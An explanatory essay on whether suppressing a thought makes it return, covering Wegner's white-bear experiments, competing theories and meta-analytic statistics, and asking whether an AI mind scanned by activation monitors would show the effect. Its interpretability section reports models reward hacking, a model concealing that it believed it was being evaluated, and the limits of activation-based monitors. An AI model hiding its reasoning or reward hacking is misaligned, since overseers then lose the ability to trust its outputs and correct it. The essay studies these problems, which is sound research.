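# Does Suppressing a Watched Thought Make It Return? Ironic Rebound in Humans and Digital Minds

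## What it means to suppress a thought, and to scan a mind

Thought suppression is a deliberate attempt to keep a particular thought out of awareness, or to push it out once it has come. In the usual demonstration, a person spends five minutes trying to think about anything except a white bear, and marks a sheet of paper each time the bear comes to mind. The example goes back to Fyodor Dostoyevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* of 1863. According to Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*, a web page on the research of the psychologist Daniel Wegner, people who think aloud while trying to avoid the bear mention it about once a minute.

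In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, Wegner, Schneider, Carter and White (1987) reported a laboratory experiment in which people who had first tried to suppress thoughts of a white bear later thought of it more than people who had tried to think of it from the start. Wegner later proposed that nobody can avoid a thought without watching for it, and that the watching keeps the thought close to mind.

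If that is right, the problem may not be limited to human brains. Engineers can already read part of what goes on inside AI language models, and if anyone ever builds a computer simulation of a human brain, it could be inspected in far more detail. The first question is whether watching for a forbidden thought makes it return. The second is whether the same would happen in a digital mind whose thoughts someone else is scanning.

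### What counts as a return

The target thought is the thought a person tries not to have, and an intrusion is an unwanted return of that thought to awareness. Intrusions alone are weak evidence that suppression backfires. Someone who tries not to think of a bear may still think of it five times in five minutes, but they might have thought of it more often if they hadn't tried to suppress it. To show that suppression backfires, a researcher has to compare people who are suppressing the thought with people who are not.

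Such a comparison can reveal two different effects. Immediate enhancement means more target thoughts during suppression than in a comparison group that is not suppressing. Rebound means more target thoughts after suppression ends than in a comparison group that did not suppress. The white-bear procedure can test for both because it follows a period of suppression with a period in which the thought is welcome. The counts below are invented to show how a study can find either effect without the other.

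| Invented study | Task in the first period | Bear thoughts in the first period | Bear thoughts in the second period, when everyone thinks of the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suppress the bear | 5 | 14 |
| A | Think of the bear | 12 | 10 |
| B | Suppress the bear | 15 | 9 |
| B | Think of the bear | 12 | 10 |

In study A, the suppressors have the thought less often than the others while they are trying to suppress it (5 times against 12), but more often once they stop (14 against 10). This is a rebound without immediate enhancement. In study B, the suppressors think of the bear more often than people who are thinking of it on purpose, but the difference nearly disappears afterward. This is immediate enhancement without a rebound. Saying only that "suppression backfires" leaves out whether it does so during suppression or afterward, and the two effects need different explanations.

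It also doesn't specify the comparison group. Suppose study A had another group, free to think about anything, whose members thought of the bear twice in the first period. The suppressors' 5 thoughts would be immediate enhancement compared with this group, but a success compared with the group concentrating on the bear. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, limited their analysis to studies in which the comparison group concentrated on the target, and pooled 31 of them. They reasoned that suppressing and concentrating are both efforts toward a goal, and that both can fail, especially under cognitive load, which is a second demand that uses up mental capacity, such as remembering digits or working against the clock. People who are free to think about anything have no such goal, so they can't fail in this way.

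Comparing suppression with concentration suits a test of Wegner's theory, which predicts failures of both. It is less suited to the ordinary worry that trying not to think about something backfires. A dieter who tries not to think about cake would more realistically leave the subject alone than spend five minutes deliberately thinking about it. A concentration group also makes immediate enhancement very hard to show, because the suppressors have to think about the target more than people who are trying to think about it.

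The same group may provide too low a baseline for measuring rebound. By the second period, its members have already spent several minutes thinking about the bear and may have run out of things to think about it. Some experimenters avoid this problem by giving the two groups their tasks in opposite orders and comparing people who think of the bear after suppressing it with people who think of it first. Others use no second group and compare each person with their own baseline.

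### Occurring, lying ready, hurting

Having people mark a sheet of paper each time a thought occurs measures how often they have it, or at least how often they notice and report it. Accessibility is how easily a thought is activated, whether or not the person is having it at the moment. Researchers measure it indirectly. In one task, people name the ink colors of printed words, and they are slower when the word is one they are trying not to think about, apparently because its meaning grabs their attention. In another, they give word associations under time pressure and blurt out the forbidden word. In a third, they unscramble sentences, and the experimenter calculates what share of the results relate to the target thought.

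These measures do not always agree with people's own reports. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009), a review of two decades of this work, reports that the return of a thought during suppression appears only sporadically when people say what they are thinking, but readily in measures of automatic reactions. A person may be slow to name the color of the word "bear" and still truthfully report not thinking of a bear. Whether the thought has returned in such a case depends partly on how "return" is defined. The definition matters in practice when a scanner is involved, because a sensitive enough device might flag a readiness to think of something that the person never experienced as a thought.

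Distress is also separate from how often a thought occurs. People can think of a white bear many times without getting upset, while a single thought of a dead child can ruin a day. Researchers sometimes use bodily arousal as a stand-in for emotion. Wegner describes an experiment in which people trying not to think about sex showed greater arousal, judging by the skin conductance of their fingers, than people suppressing a neutral topic. The rise was as large as in people who were concentrating on sex. But skin conductance rises with excitement as well as dread, and it doesn't measure how often a thought occurs. A treatment could make a thought less distressing without making it less frequent, and most patients would probably call that a cure.

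### Two kinds of digital mind

A digital mind is any mind, or candidate for one, that runs on a computer. Two kinds matter here, and they differ in almost every way relevant to suppression.

An emulated brain is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but such an emulation would inherit the human way of controlling thoughts. Recording its states would be easy, since the computer must already hold a value for every simulated cell and connection to run the simulation. Interpreting them would be hard, because someone would still have to work out which pattern of activity in that particular brain amounts to thinking of a white bear.

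A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. It is an open question whether it has thoughts in the sense that a person does, but researchers can test the narrower question of whether it represents a given concept internally at a given moment.

They do so through the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes its input. Activations carry rich information about what the model is doing, but people can't understand them as raw lists of numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell from activations whether the network is representing some concept.

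Probes have to learn from labeled examples, a requirement that Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, try to avoid by reading single neurons instead. Probes also pick up correlations rather than causes, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If all the examples used to train a white-bear probe came from stories about the Arctic, the probe might detect snow instead of white bears. Probes can still be useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

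A probe tests only for what its builder chose in advance. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic is more open-ended because it turns activations into ordinary prose. It uses two copies of the language model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so.

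Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. One reason for using them is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so someone who reads only a model's output and written reasoning may miss more and more.

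It is unclear which human measure this kind of scan resembles. A concept that appears in the activations but never in the text could be like a thought that a person has but doesn't mention, or like the readiness that slows color-naming without any thought occurring. A probe that detects the concept of bears also doesn't measure distress.

### The monitor inside and the monitor outside

According to Wegner, the mind that suppresses a thought also watches for it. Most of the effort goes into finding something else to think about, while a small part of the mind, called the monitoring process, unconsciously searches for the unwanted thought. This search makes the thought more likely to appear.

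An external monitor is a device or program outside a mind that reads its states and flags particular thoughts. A probe can run on a separate machine, searching a copy of the mind's activations with a precise numerical template for "white bear". As long as the probe sends no results back, the template doesn't make any thought easier to activate in that mind. Taken literally, then, Wegner's mechanism gives no reason to expect that scanning alone would bring a thought back.

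At least two things could restore the connection. The scanner might report its findings to the mind it scans, and a message that it had detected a thought of a bear would remind that mind of bears. Or the mind might know about the scanner and have something to lose, as people facing evaluation may. *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation* (Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth, 2014) points out that one way to cope with worry about being evaluated is to suppress thoughts of it, and that trying to do so might produce more of them.

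An emulated human could presumably watch its own thoughts in the same way, since it would have the same machinery. Some direct evidence for language models comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which researchers planted a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed. To get the concept of capital letters, for instance, they recorded the model's activations on a text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. They then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

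Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. With nothing injected, the standard versions of the models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. This suggests the models could detect their own states, but unreliably. Newer models have since overtaken them. The models also showed this ability when someone asked, whereas Wegner's monitoring process needs no further prompting once a person has decided to suppress a thought, and it continues whether or not the person wants it to.

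A scanner can add to a mind's own monitoring or replace it. A mind that fears the scanner may check itself harder, hoping to catch the thought of a white bear before the scanner does. A mind that trusts the scanner, or doesn't care what it finds, could stop checking and leave the job to the scanner, much as some people stop proofreading once the spell-checker is on. If Wegner was right that checking for a thought helps bring it back, only the mind that keeps checking itself should have the white-bear problem.

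## Why a suppressed thought might come back

Whether checking for a thought helps bring it back depends on what the checking involves. Wegner proposed a theory of this in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), seven years after publishing the first white-bear experiments. The theory covers any attempt to control one's own state of mind, such as concentrating, falling asleep or cheering up. Wegner expected control to go wrong most obviously in suppression.

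### Two searches

Suppose someone decides not to think about a white bear. Besides the monitoring process, this decision starts a second search, which Wegner called the operating process. It looks for other things to think about, such as the pattern on the curtains or plans for dinner. This search is conscious and takes effort, and other demands on attention can easily interrupt it. The monitoring process takes little effort and continues for as long as the person intends to avoid the thought. When it finds signs of the bear among memories and sensations that haven't yet reached awareness, it restarts the operating process, which finds a new distraction.

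The monitoring process needs some description of its target. Without a representation of white bears, it couldn't recognize a thought about one. *No sound is more distracting*, a study of people trying not to hear certain sounds, likewise treats the suppressed material as a necessary part of the monitoring process.

But a system can hold a description of something without bringing it about. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a stored one, and the comparison doesn't heat the room. Wegner therefore needed a second claim, specifically about human minds, that looking for a thought makes it more accessible, much as hearing the word "bear" would. In a later review, he contrasted this active search with the passive monitors of ordinary control systems. The theory depends on this second claim, which only experiments can test.

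The theory also explains why suppression should backfire more than concentration. Someone concentrating on a white bear has to monitor for everything that isn't a white bear, which spreads any priming across countless possible thoughts, while someone suppressing the bear monitors only for the bear. Wegner points out in *Why the Mind Wanders* that the bear is also an obvious reminder of what the person is trying to do.

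### When effort runs short

Cognitive load reduces the capacity of the operating process but leaves the monitoring process nearly intact, so the person finds fewer distractions while the monitoring process keeps making the bear more accessible. Load should therefore push people's thoughts toward the bear, in addition to making those thoughts harder to control.

Wegner and Erber tested this in 1992, using time pressure as the mental load. They told people either to think or not to think about a word such as "house", then asked for associations to other words. When rushed, people trying not to think of "house" often said it in response to related words such as "home". They said it more often than people who were also suppressing it but were not rushed, and more often than rushed people who were trying to think about it.

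In a 1993 experiment, people wrote about a personal success or failure and then tried either to think or not to think about it. Meanwhile, they identified the colors of words on a screen while remembering a two-digit or five-digit number. With five digits to remember, people suppressing the topic responded more slowly to words that named it ("success" or "failure") than to unrelated words, while people concentrating on the topic responded more slowly to unrelated words. Wegner argued that people who had merely forgotten their instructions would respond to both kinds of word at the same speed. The theory predicts both effects, but an earlier color-naming experiment had found only the one for suppression.

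Another experiment used a comparison group with no instruction. People completed sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are...", and some had been told to avoid being sexist. With up to ten seconds to answer, those people gave fewer sexist completions than the comparison group. When they had to answer immediately, they gave more. This happened in both men and women, regardless of their attitudes toward women.

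These results fit the theory, but load may do more than use up capacity. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, point out that the usual load tasks make people switch between activities. Switching can interrupt a method of suppression before it has time to work, and it can improve memory for irrelevant material. They suggest that a load without switching might not bring the thought back. They also object to the original instruction to ring a bell "every time" the bear came to mind, because it implies that the bear will come to mind.

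### Looking for two kinds of control in the brain

If suppression involves one process that continues throughout and another that responds to lapses, the two might produce different patterns of brain activity. Mitchell, Heatherton, Wegner and colleagues (2007) looked for such patterns in 17 people in *Separating Sustained From Transient Aspects of Cognitive Control During Thought Suppression*. In the scanner, a red traffic light meant people should avoid thinking about a white bear for two minutes, and a green light meant they could think about anything, including the bear. Either way, they pressed a button whenever the bear came to mind, so the researchers could separate activity that lasted the whole two minutes from activity that followed a particular thought.

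Part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people do what a task requires, was more active throughout suppression than during free thought. The anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict, was briefly more active when people thought of a bear while the thought was forbidden than when it was permitted. In 12 minutes of each condition, people reported an average of 42.6 forbidden thoughts and 39.4 permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

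The scans support the idea of two kinds of control, but these don't exactly match Wegner's two processes. In Mitchell and colleagues' account, the sustained process keeps the forbidden thought represented, and the momentary process calls for more control after a lapse. In Wegner's theory, keeping watch is almost effortless, and most of the effort goes into finding distractions. Sustained prefrontal activity could come from either watching or finding distractions. The scans also can't show that watching for the bear made people think of it. The similar counts of bear thoughts during suppression and free thought don't settle this either, because the same people alternated between the two, and any rebound would have raised the count during free thought.

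### After the effort stops

To explain a rebound, we also have to assume that the monitoring process continues or that its effects linger after suppression ends. Once people are free to think about the bear, they no longer need distractions, and the operating process stops. If monitoring and its effects ended at the same moment, nothing would bring the thought back to mind.

*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) summarizes the usual explanation, which is that the monitoring process keeps the thought accessible after the effort to suppress it ends. But Wegner wrote that both processes disappear when a person no longer intends to control their thoughts. To explain rebound, one has to assume either that the monitoring process is slow to shut down or that the accessibility it produced takes time to fade. Both assumptions are plausible, but the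 theory needs neither to explain failures during suppression, so it explains those more directly than it explains rebound.

A toy model makes the reasoning easier to follow. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published model, and its numbers don't come from any experiment:

thoughts per minute = baseline + push from monitoring − removal by effort

Suppose a person normally thinks of the bear once a minute. During suppression, monitoring adds 0.5 thoughts per minute and effort removes 0.9. Under mental load, effort removes only 0.2. When the person stops trying, effort removes none, but monitoring's effect continues for a while.

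| Situation | With an internal monitor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing with full attention | 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 | 1.0 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Suppressing under load | 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 1.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Just after effort stops | 1.0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.0 + 0 − 0 = 1.0 |
| Never suppressed | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With an internal monitor, suppression works until cognitive load interferes, and then the thought occurs more often than it would for someone who never suppressed it. After the effort stops, the thought rebounds to a rate of 1.5, compared with 1.0, but this rebound does not occur without the monitor.

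The figures in the right-hand column hold only if effort works just as well without a monitor. It may work less well, because the monitor restarts the search for distractions when that search lapses. If losing the monitor reduced removal from 0.9 to 0.4, the person would have 0.6 bear thoughts per minute, the same as with the monitor, but there would still be no rebound.

People with massive damage to the frontal lobes may give some idea of what losing a monitor is like. Wegner cites the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's descriptions of patients who could not tell when they had made a mistake. A patient asked to squeeze a bulb three times might squeeze it six times and then say they had done it three times. Wegner left open whether these patients lack the monitoring process in the theory. If they do, they have lost the ability to notice their own mistakes along with the rebound.

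### Distractors that become reminders

Wegner had another explanation for the rebound before proposing the 1994 theory. A person trying not to think about a bear might look at a lamp, then a clock, then the door. Since they use each object to distract themselves from the bear, they may come to associate the object with it. When they are later free to think about the bear, the objects around them remind them of it.

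In 1991, Wegner and three colleagues tested this with slide shows that stood in for people's surroundings. People watched one set of slides while suppressing a thought, then either the same set or a different one when they were free to think about it. The rebound was stronger when the slides stayed the same, which fits the idea that the slides had become reminders. Monitoring alone doesn't easily explain this, because a lingering internal monitor should keep working whichever slides people watch.

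The reminder account also predicts that giving people one distractor to return to will reduce the rebound, because they would associate fewer of the things around them with the suppressed thought. In the second experiment in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, people given a single distracting thought to use were less preoccupied with the bear later.

Reminders can also explain why a thought might rebound without any load. As Wang and colleagues point out, people with plenty of capacity find distractors easily, and those distractors can become reminders. Under load, people find fewer distractors, but their failures to suppress the thought may leave it more accessible, which would also favor a rebound. Reminders can't easily explain why someone thinks of the bear within seconds of starting to suppress it, before they have had time to associate distractors with it.

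### Taking an intrusion for a wish

Jens Förster and Nira Liberman proposed that whether a suppressed thought returns depends on how people interpret their failures to suppress it. Someone who keeps thinking about a bear while trying not to may conclude that they must want to think about it. This belief gives them a motive to think about the bear, and the thought stays accessible until they satisfy that motive.

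In experiments published in 2001, Förster and Liberman varied how people explained the difficulty of suppression. People who expected it to be easy took intrusions as a sign that they wanted to think the thought. As Slepian and colleagues explain, people who expected it to be hard could blame the task instead. The rebound was weaker when people had this other explanation. If a different explanation can reduce the rebound, an automatic search that runs outside awareness can't be the only cause.

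Denzler, Förster and colleagues extended the idea to behavior in *Aggressive, funny, and thirsty*. In one experiment, people who had suppressed thoughts of thirst later drank more. This fits the inferred-desire account, in which suppression leaves people wanting what they tried not to think about. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that thoughts of thirst became more accessible and led people to drink without their inferring anything about what they wanted.

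### The urge to resist a prohibition

Psychological reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone else has restricted, so telling people not to think about a bear might make them want to think about it. Wegner and colleagues rejected this explanation in 1987 because they saw no reason for a prohibition to provoke more reactance than an order to think about the bear.

Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023) suggest in *Taming the white bear* that a suppressed thought may return because people rebel against the instruction. Someone told not to think about a bear has an obvious way to defy the order, while someone told to think about a bear has no particular alternative to pursue. They cite a pilot study in which 181 students received candy. Students told not to eat it rated the restriction on their freedom at 6.81 out of 9, compared with 5.80 for students given no instructions. Those told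 to eat the candy felt no more restricted in eating other things than a comparison group did.

In the main experiment, 108 students spent the usual five minutes marking each white-bear thought on paper. Half of the instructions were simply to try not to think of a white bear. The other half added, "but of course if you need to, feel free." The students also had to remember either one digit or nine.

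| Instruction | White-bear thoughts, one digit | White-bear thoughts, nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| Try not to think of a white bear | 3.19 | 6.00 |
| Try not to, but feel free if you need to | 2.77 | 3.19 |

The heavier load nearly doubled the number of white-bear thoughts under the standard instruction, but made little difference when participants had permission to fail. In Wegner's theory, remembering nine digits should interfere with the operating process in both groups, so this result seems hard to explain by mental capacity alone.

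But the students with permission may have tried less hard, so Wallaert and colleagues asked other students to rate their effort. In a sample of 40, ratings were almost the same under the two instructions. In a sample of 339, students with permission reported less effort, at 4.53 out of 9 compared with 5.23. The researchers argue that suppression needed less effort because it had become easier. Another possible explanation, consistent with Wegner's theory, is that people who care less about avoiding the bear also watch for it less. The experiment didn't measure monitoring, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

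The study also doesn't test for a rebound, because it ended with the suppression period. Reactance should matter most when someone else forbids the thought, and Wallaert and colleagues expect little of it when people suppress a thought for their own reasons. If they are right, reactance may explain a good deal about students told to suppress a thought in a laboratory, but much less about a dieter who has decided not to think about cake.

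### Throwing a thought out or keeping it out

Suppression could mean rejecting a thought once it has arrived, or preventing it from arriving. In *If you don't let it in*, Fradkin and Eldar (2022) used word associations to tell these apart. They analyzed data from 80 people, who each saw 60 words five times, in random order, and typed an association each time. Half were free to repeat themselves. The other half, the suppression group, lost a bonus whenever they repeated an answer to the same word. Someone in that group who had answered "table" with "chair" had to find something else next time, such as "desk".

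If people could keep "chair" from coming to mind, they should find "desk" quickly because it would have less competition, but they should be slower if "chair" came to mind first and they had to reject it. The suppression group slowed down more than the other group when giving new answers to familiar words, even when their earlier answers had been weak associations. This suggests that people mostly dealt with unwanted associations after they came to mind.

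To look for subtler kinds of prevention, Fradkin and Eldar fitted a mathematical model to the answers and response times. In the model, the probability that an association comes to mind is its strength divided by the total strength of all the associations with that word. Once a person has given an answer, its strength changes as follows:

new strength = old strength × e^ρ

A positive ρ means the old answer has become more likely to come to mind than it was originally, while a negative ρ would mean that people had made it less likely. If the old answer does come to mind, the person rejects it with probability α and tries again.

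In the suppression group, α averaged about 0.7, so people rejected most of the repeated associations that came to mind. Their ρ averaged 1.41, compared with 3.07 for people who were free to repeat themselves. At those averages, giving an answer once multiplies its strength by about 4 in the suppression group and by about 22 in the other group. For example, if "chair" started with 20% of the total strength of all associations with "table", giving it once would raise its chance of coming to mind first next time to about 51% in the suppression group and 84% in the other.

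Rejecting an association helped only briefly. The best-fitting model assumed that it could not be the very next one to come to mind, so people did not get stuck on "chair", but it could return after that. Rejecting one old answer also didn't help people keep out the others. Prevention reduced how much stronger an old answer became, but ρ was positive for every participant, so nobody made an old answer less likely to return than it had been at the start.

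Some of the difference in ρ may come from practice, since people who were free to repeat their answers did so much more often. The bonus also depended on what people typed, and nobody told them to avoid thinking of old answers. Still, the results suggest that a thought may also return because having it once makes it more likely to come back, whether or not anything is watching for it. The results apply to familiar associations, whereas experiments on newly learned word pairs suggest that people can sometimes keep themselves from retrieving a memory.

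### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations may be right. Niczyporuk concludes that no single theory easily accounts for all the white-bear results, largely because the results are so inconsistent. But the explanations make different predictions about a mind that loses only its internal monitor.

| Account | What brings the thought back | What should abolish the return | Would removing the internal monitor help? |
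|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic monitoring | Watching for the thought makes it more accessible, and effort no longer keeps it out | Stopping the watch and letting its effects fade | Yes, though finding distractions might become harder |
| Reminders | Distractors and surroundings have become associated with the thought | Moving to surroundings with no such associations | Probably not, since the associations could still form |
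| Inferred desire | People take intrusions as evidence that they want the thought | Blaming the difficulty on the task, or satisfying the supposed desire | Only if it left fewer intrusions to explain |
| Reactance | A prohibition makes people want to defy it | Removing the prohibition, or giving permission to fail | No, since the prohibition would remain |
| Strengthening through use | Having the thought strengthens its association with whatever prompted it | Preventing the strengthening, which people in the word-association study managed only in part | Only if the thought occurred less often as a result |

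## White-bear experiments and what their pooled results show

Competing explanations for why suppressed thoughts return matter only if those thoughts return more than they would without suppression. The evidence begins with two experiments published in 1987, and researchers have since pooled the results of dozens more. The pooled evidence is stronger for immediate enhancement under cognitive load than for the well-known rebound after suppression ends, but it is limited for both.

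### The two experiments of 1987

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked people to say whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. Both the mentions and the bell rings showed that people failed to suppress the thought. The researchers then asked the same people to think about the bear for five minutes. A second group got the two instructions in the opposite order.

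The researchers tested for a rebound by comparing how often each group thought about the bear when told to do so. People who had already suppressed the thought had it more often than people who began by thinking about it. During suppression, however, people thought about the bear less than those who were told to think about it, as Slepian and colleagues point out. The experiment therefore found a rebound after suppression but no immediate enhancement during it, at least compared with people who were trying to think about the bear.

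Swapping the order of the tasks meant that one group thought about the bear in the first five minutes of the experiment and the other in the second five. Clark, Ball and Pape raised this problem in 1991, and Wang and colleagues accept that fatigue rather than suppression could affect the comparison. Practice at thinking aloud could also affect it.

The second experiment replicated the finding and added a group who were told to think of a red Volkswagen if the white bear came to mind. When later allowed to think about the bear, this group was less preoccupied with it than people who had suppressed it without a distractor.

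This second comparison avoids the task-order problem because both groups suppressed thoughts of the bear first and thought about it second, so fatigue and practice should have affected them equally. It is good evidence that how people suppress a thought affects how much they think about it later. But it doesn't show whether ordinary suppression raises bear thoughts above their normal level or whether thinking about the Volkswagen lowered them.

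Wang and colleagues left out of their meta-analysis any groups that were given a fixed distractor, such as a Volkswagen. They argue that having something to think about, as well as something to avoid, makes the task more like concentration. Their pooled figures therefore apply to people who had to find their own distractions.

### Suppression under time pressure

Wegner and Erber's 1992 experiments shifted attention from what happens after suppression to what happens during it. In the word-association experiment, trying to suppress a word made it come to mind more readily during suppression only when people had to answer quickly. When they had time to answer, people suppressing a word were less preoccupied with it than people concentrating on it.

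A second experiment replaced the time pressure with a number to remember. People named the colors of words while holding the number in mind, and the forbidden word slowed them down. Because the two experiments used different kinds of load and different measures, a quirk of one task is less likely to explain the result.

Both measures are indirect, however, and show how accessible a word was rather than whether people were thinking about it.

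Mamat and colleagues' objection about switching between activities applies in particular to the word-association task. People have to suppress one word while listening to another and saying what it brings to mind. Switching to word association partly shuts down the suppression, and people must overcome this each time they go back to suppressing.

### Early attempts to repeat the rebound

Other laboratories soon tried the white-bear procedure, with mixed results. Scheibner's (2025) University of Groningen bachelor's thesis, *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect*, names Clark and colleagues (1991) and Merckelbach and colleagues (1991) among the attempts that cast doubt on the original finding. Making the target more personally relevant, on the suspicion that a white bear means too little to people, did not bring out the rebound.

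Rutledge and colleagues (1993) reported that people who rebounded differed from those who didn't on measures of cognitive performance. But dividing people this way after an experiment is risky, because counts of bear thoughts vary by chance. Some participants will appear to rebound even if suppression has no lasting effect on anyone.

*Suppression of Negative and Neutral Thoughts* describes an experiment comparing thoughts of a white bear with a negative thought that had recently troubled each participant. Thoughts of the bear declined throughout the session. Participants who first suppressed their own negative thought had it nearly three times as often once they no longer had to suppress it.

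A threefold rise is not necessarily a rebound. People who successfully suppress a thought will have it more often when they stop suppressing it, even if they only return to their usual rate. Suppose someone usually has a thought six times in five minutes and suppression cuts this to two. Returning to six would triple the count even if suppression had no lasting effect.

### Three meta-analyses

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) published the earliest of three meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) on this subject, under the same title as the 1987 paper, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*. They found a small to moderate rebound, whose size depended on the target thought and on how researchers counted its occurrences. People with clinical diagnoses did not rebound more than others, but few of the studies included such people. According to the emotion regulation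 chapter of an online psychology textbook (*Chapter 14*), the analysis combined 28 studies and found that target thoughts decreased during suppression and increased afterward.

Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012) again found a rebound but no immediate enhancement. Like the earlier team, they compared suppression with concentration. Wang and colleagues objected that neither team had tested suppression separately with and without cognitive load. Wegner expected immediate enhancement mainly under load, so averaging the two conditions could hide it.

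Their own analysis covered 31 studies published between 1987 and 2015. From these they took 83 effect sizes, 42 for the period of suppression and 41 for the period afterward. They expressed each as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average for suppressors − average for the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ. If suppressors average 11 bear thoughts, the comparison group averages 10, and the standard deviation is 5, then *d* is 0.2. A positive *d* means the suppressors had more target thoughts, or found them more accessible.

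| When and how researchers measured the thought | Effect sizes | People | *d* (95% confidence interval) | *d* after correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | −0.53 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) | 0.52 |
| After suppression, all studies | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | −0.07 |
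| After suppression, with load during it | 3 | 81 | 0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) | 1.92 |

A *d* of 0.19 is small. If the counts in each group follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who had suppressed the thought would exceed the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if suppression had no effect. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 51% and 64%. The effect for suppression without load is far larger, since only about 8% of suppressors would exceed the average of people who were concentrating on the thought.

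Pooling also hides how often the rebound failed to appear. Niczyporuk calculates from the meta-analyses that the difference went against the predicted rebound in 18% of Abramowitz and colleagues' cases and 46% of Wang and colleagues'. Some reversals should happen by chance even if the rebound is real. With 20 people in each group and a true *d* of 0.19, about 27% of studies would show a reversal. If there were no rebound, about 50% would, which is close to the 46% in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

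### Why small studies can mislead

The studies of rebound were small. Wang and colleagues' 41 effect sizes came from 1,636 people, or about 40 people each. If 20 of them suppressed a thought and 20 didn't, the observed effect would have to be about *d* = 0.64 to reach statistical significance, more than three times the pooled estimate of 0.19. If the true effect were 0.19, such a study would have only about a 9% chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would require about 870 people.

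If many laboratories run small studies but journals mostly publish the significant ones, the published studies will tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. Averaging them will exaggerate it too, a problem called publication bias. Wang and colleagues searched for dissertations and asked researchers for unpublished studies, which should have reduced this bias, but they may still have missed some.

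A bias of this kind leaves a pattern in which smaller studies report larger effects. Statisticians can fit a line to the pattern and extend it to estimate what an extremely large study would have found. Wang and colleagues used two versions of this method, called PET and PEESE:

PET: *d* = *a* + *b* × SE

PEESE: *d* = *a* + *b* × SE²

SE is the standard error, which measures the imprecision of a study's result and is larger in smaller studies. An infinitely large study would have a standard error of zero, so *a* is the corrected effect.

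In an invented example, three studies with standard errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 report effects of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. The effect falls by 0.15 for each drop of 0.1 in the standard error, so the straight line fitted by PET reaches −0.10 at a standard error of zero, although all three studies reported a positive effect. PEESE, which fits a curve instead, gives about +0.10, so the choice of method can change the sign of the estimate.

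The PET estimate of the rebound was −0.18, and the PEESE estimate was −0.07. Researchers usually report the PEESE estimate when the PET estimate differs significantly from zero, as it did here. The PEESE estimate did not differ significantly from zero, so no reliable rebound remained after correction.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that the rebound doesn't exist. The method infers bias from a pattern and can't confirm that unpublished studies exist. It becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot, and about 72% of the variation among the rebound results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The correction also assumes that all studies measure one true effect, whereas the main analysis allowed the effect to vary.

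The correction method can go badly wrong. For rebound under load, it raised the estimate from 0.08 to 1.92 using three effect sizes.

The correction also reduced the apparent success of suppression without load, from −1.38 to −0.53. A preference for results that support Wegner's rebound wouldn't explain this. Journals might prefer significant results of any kind, or the smaller studies might have used methods that produce larger effects in both directions.

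Even without PET or PEESE, the rebound depends heavily on the small studies. The 0.19 estimate comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies and so gives small studies relatively more weight. Wang and colleagues also report a fixed-effect model, which weights each study by its precision. In that model, the rebound across the 38 effect sizes without load was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. A random-effects model is more appropriate when studies differ this much, but a robust effect should not almost disappear when larger studies get more weight.

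### What the comparison with concentration hides

The −1.38 for suppression without load is weaker evidence that people can keep a thought away than its size suggests, because the comparison groups were concentrating on the target. If everyone does roughly as they are told, the suppressors will almost automatically think of the target less than the comparison groups do.

Niczyporuk relies on this result in arguing that suppression works while people are doing it. But the −1.38 can't show that suppression works better than leaving a thought alone. A better test would be to compare suppression with a group free to think about anything, as in Niczyporuk's account of the standard white-bear experiment. Mitchell and colleagues' brain-imaging study did compare suppression with free thought, but its alternating periods left the question open.

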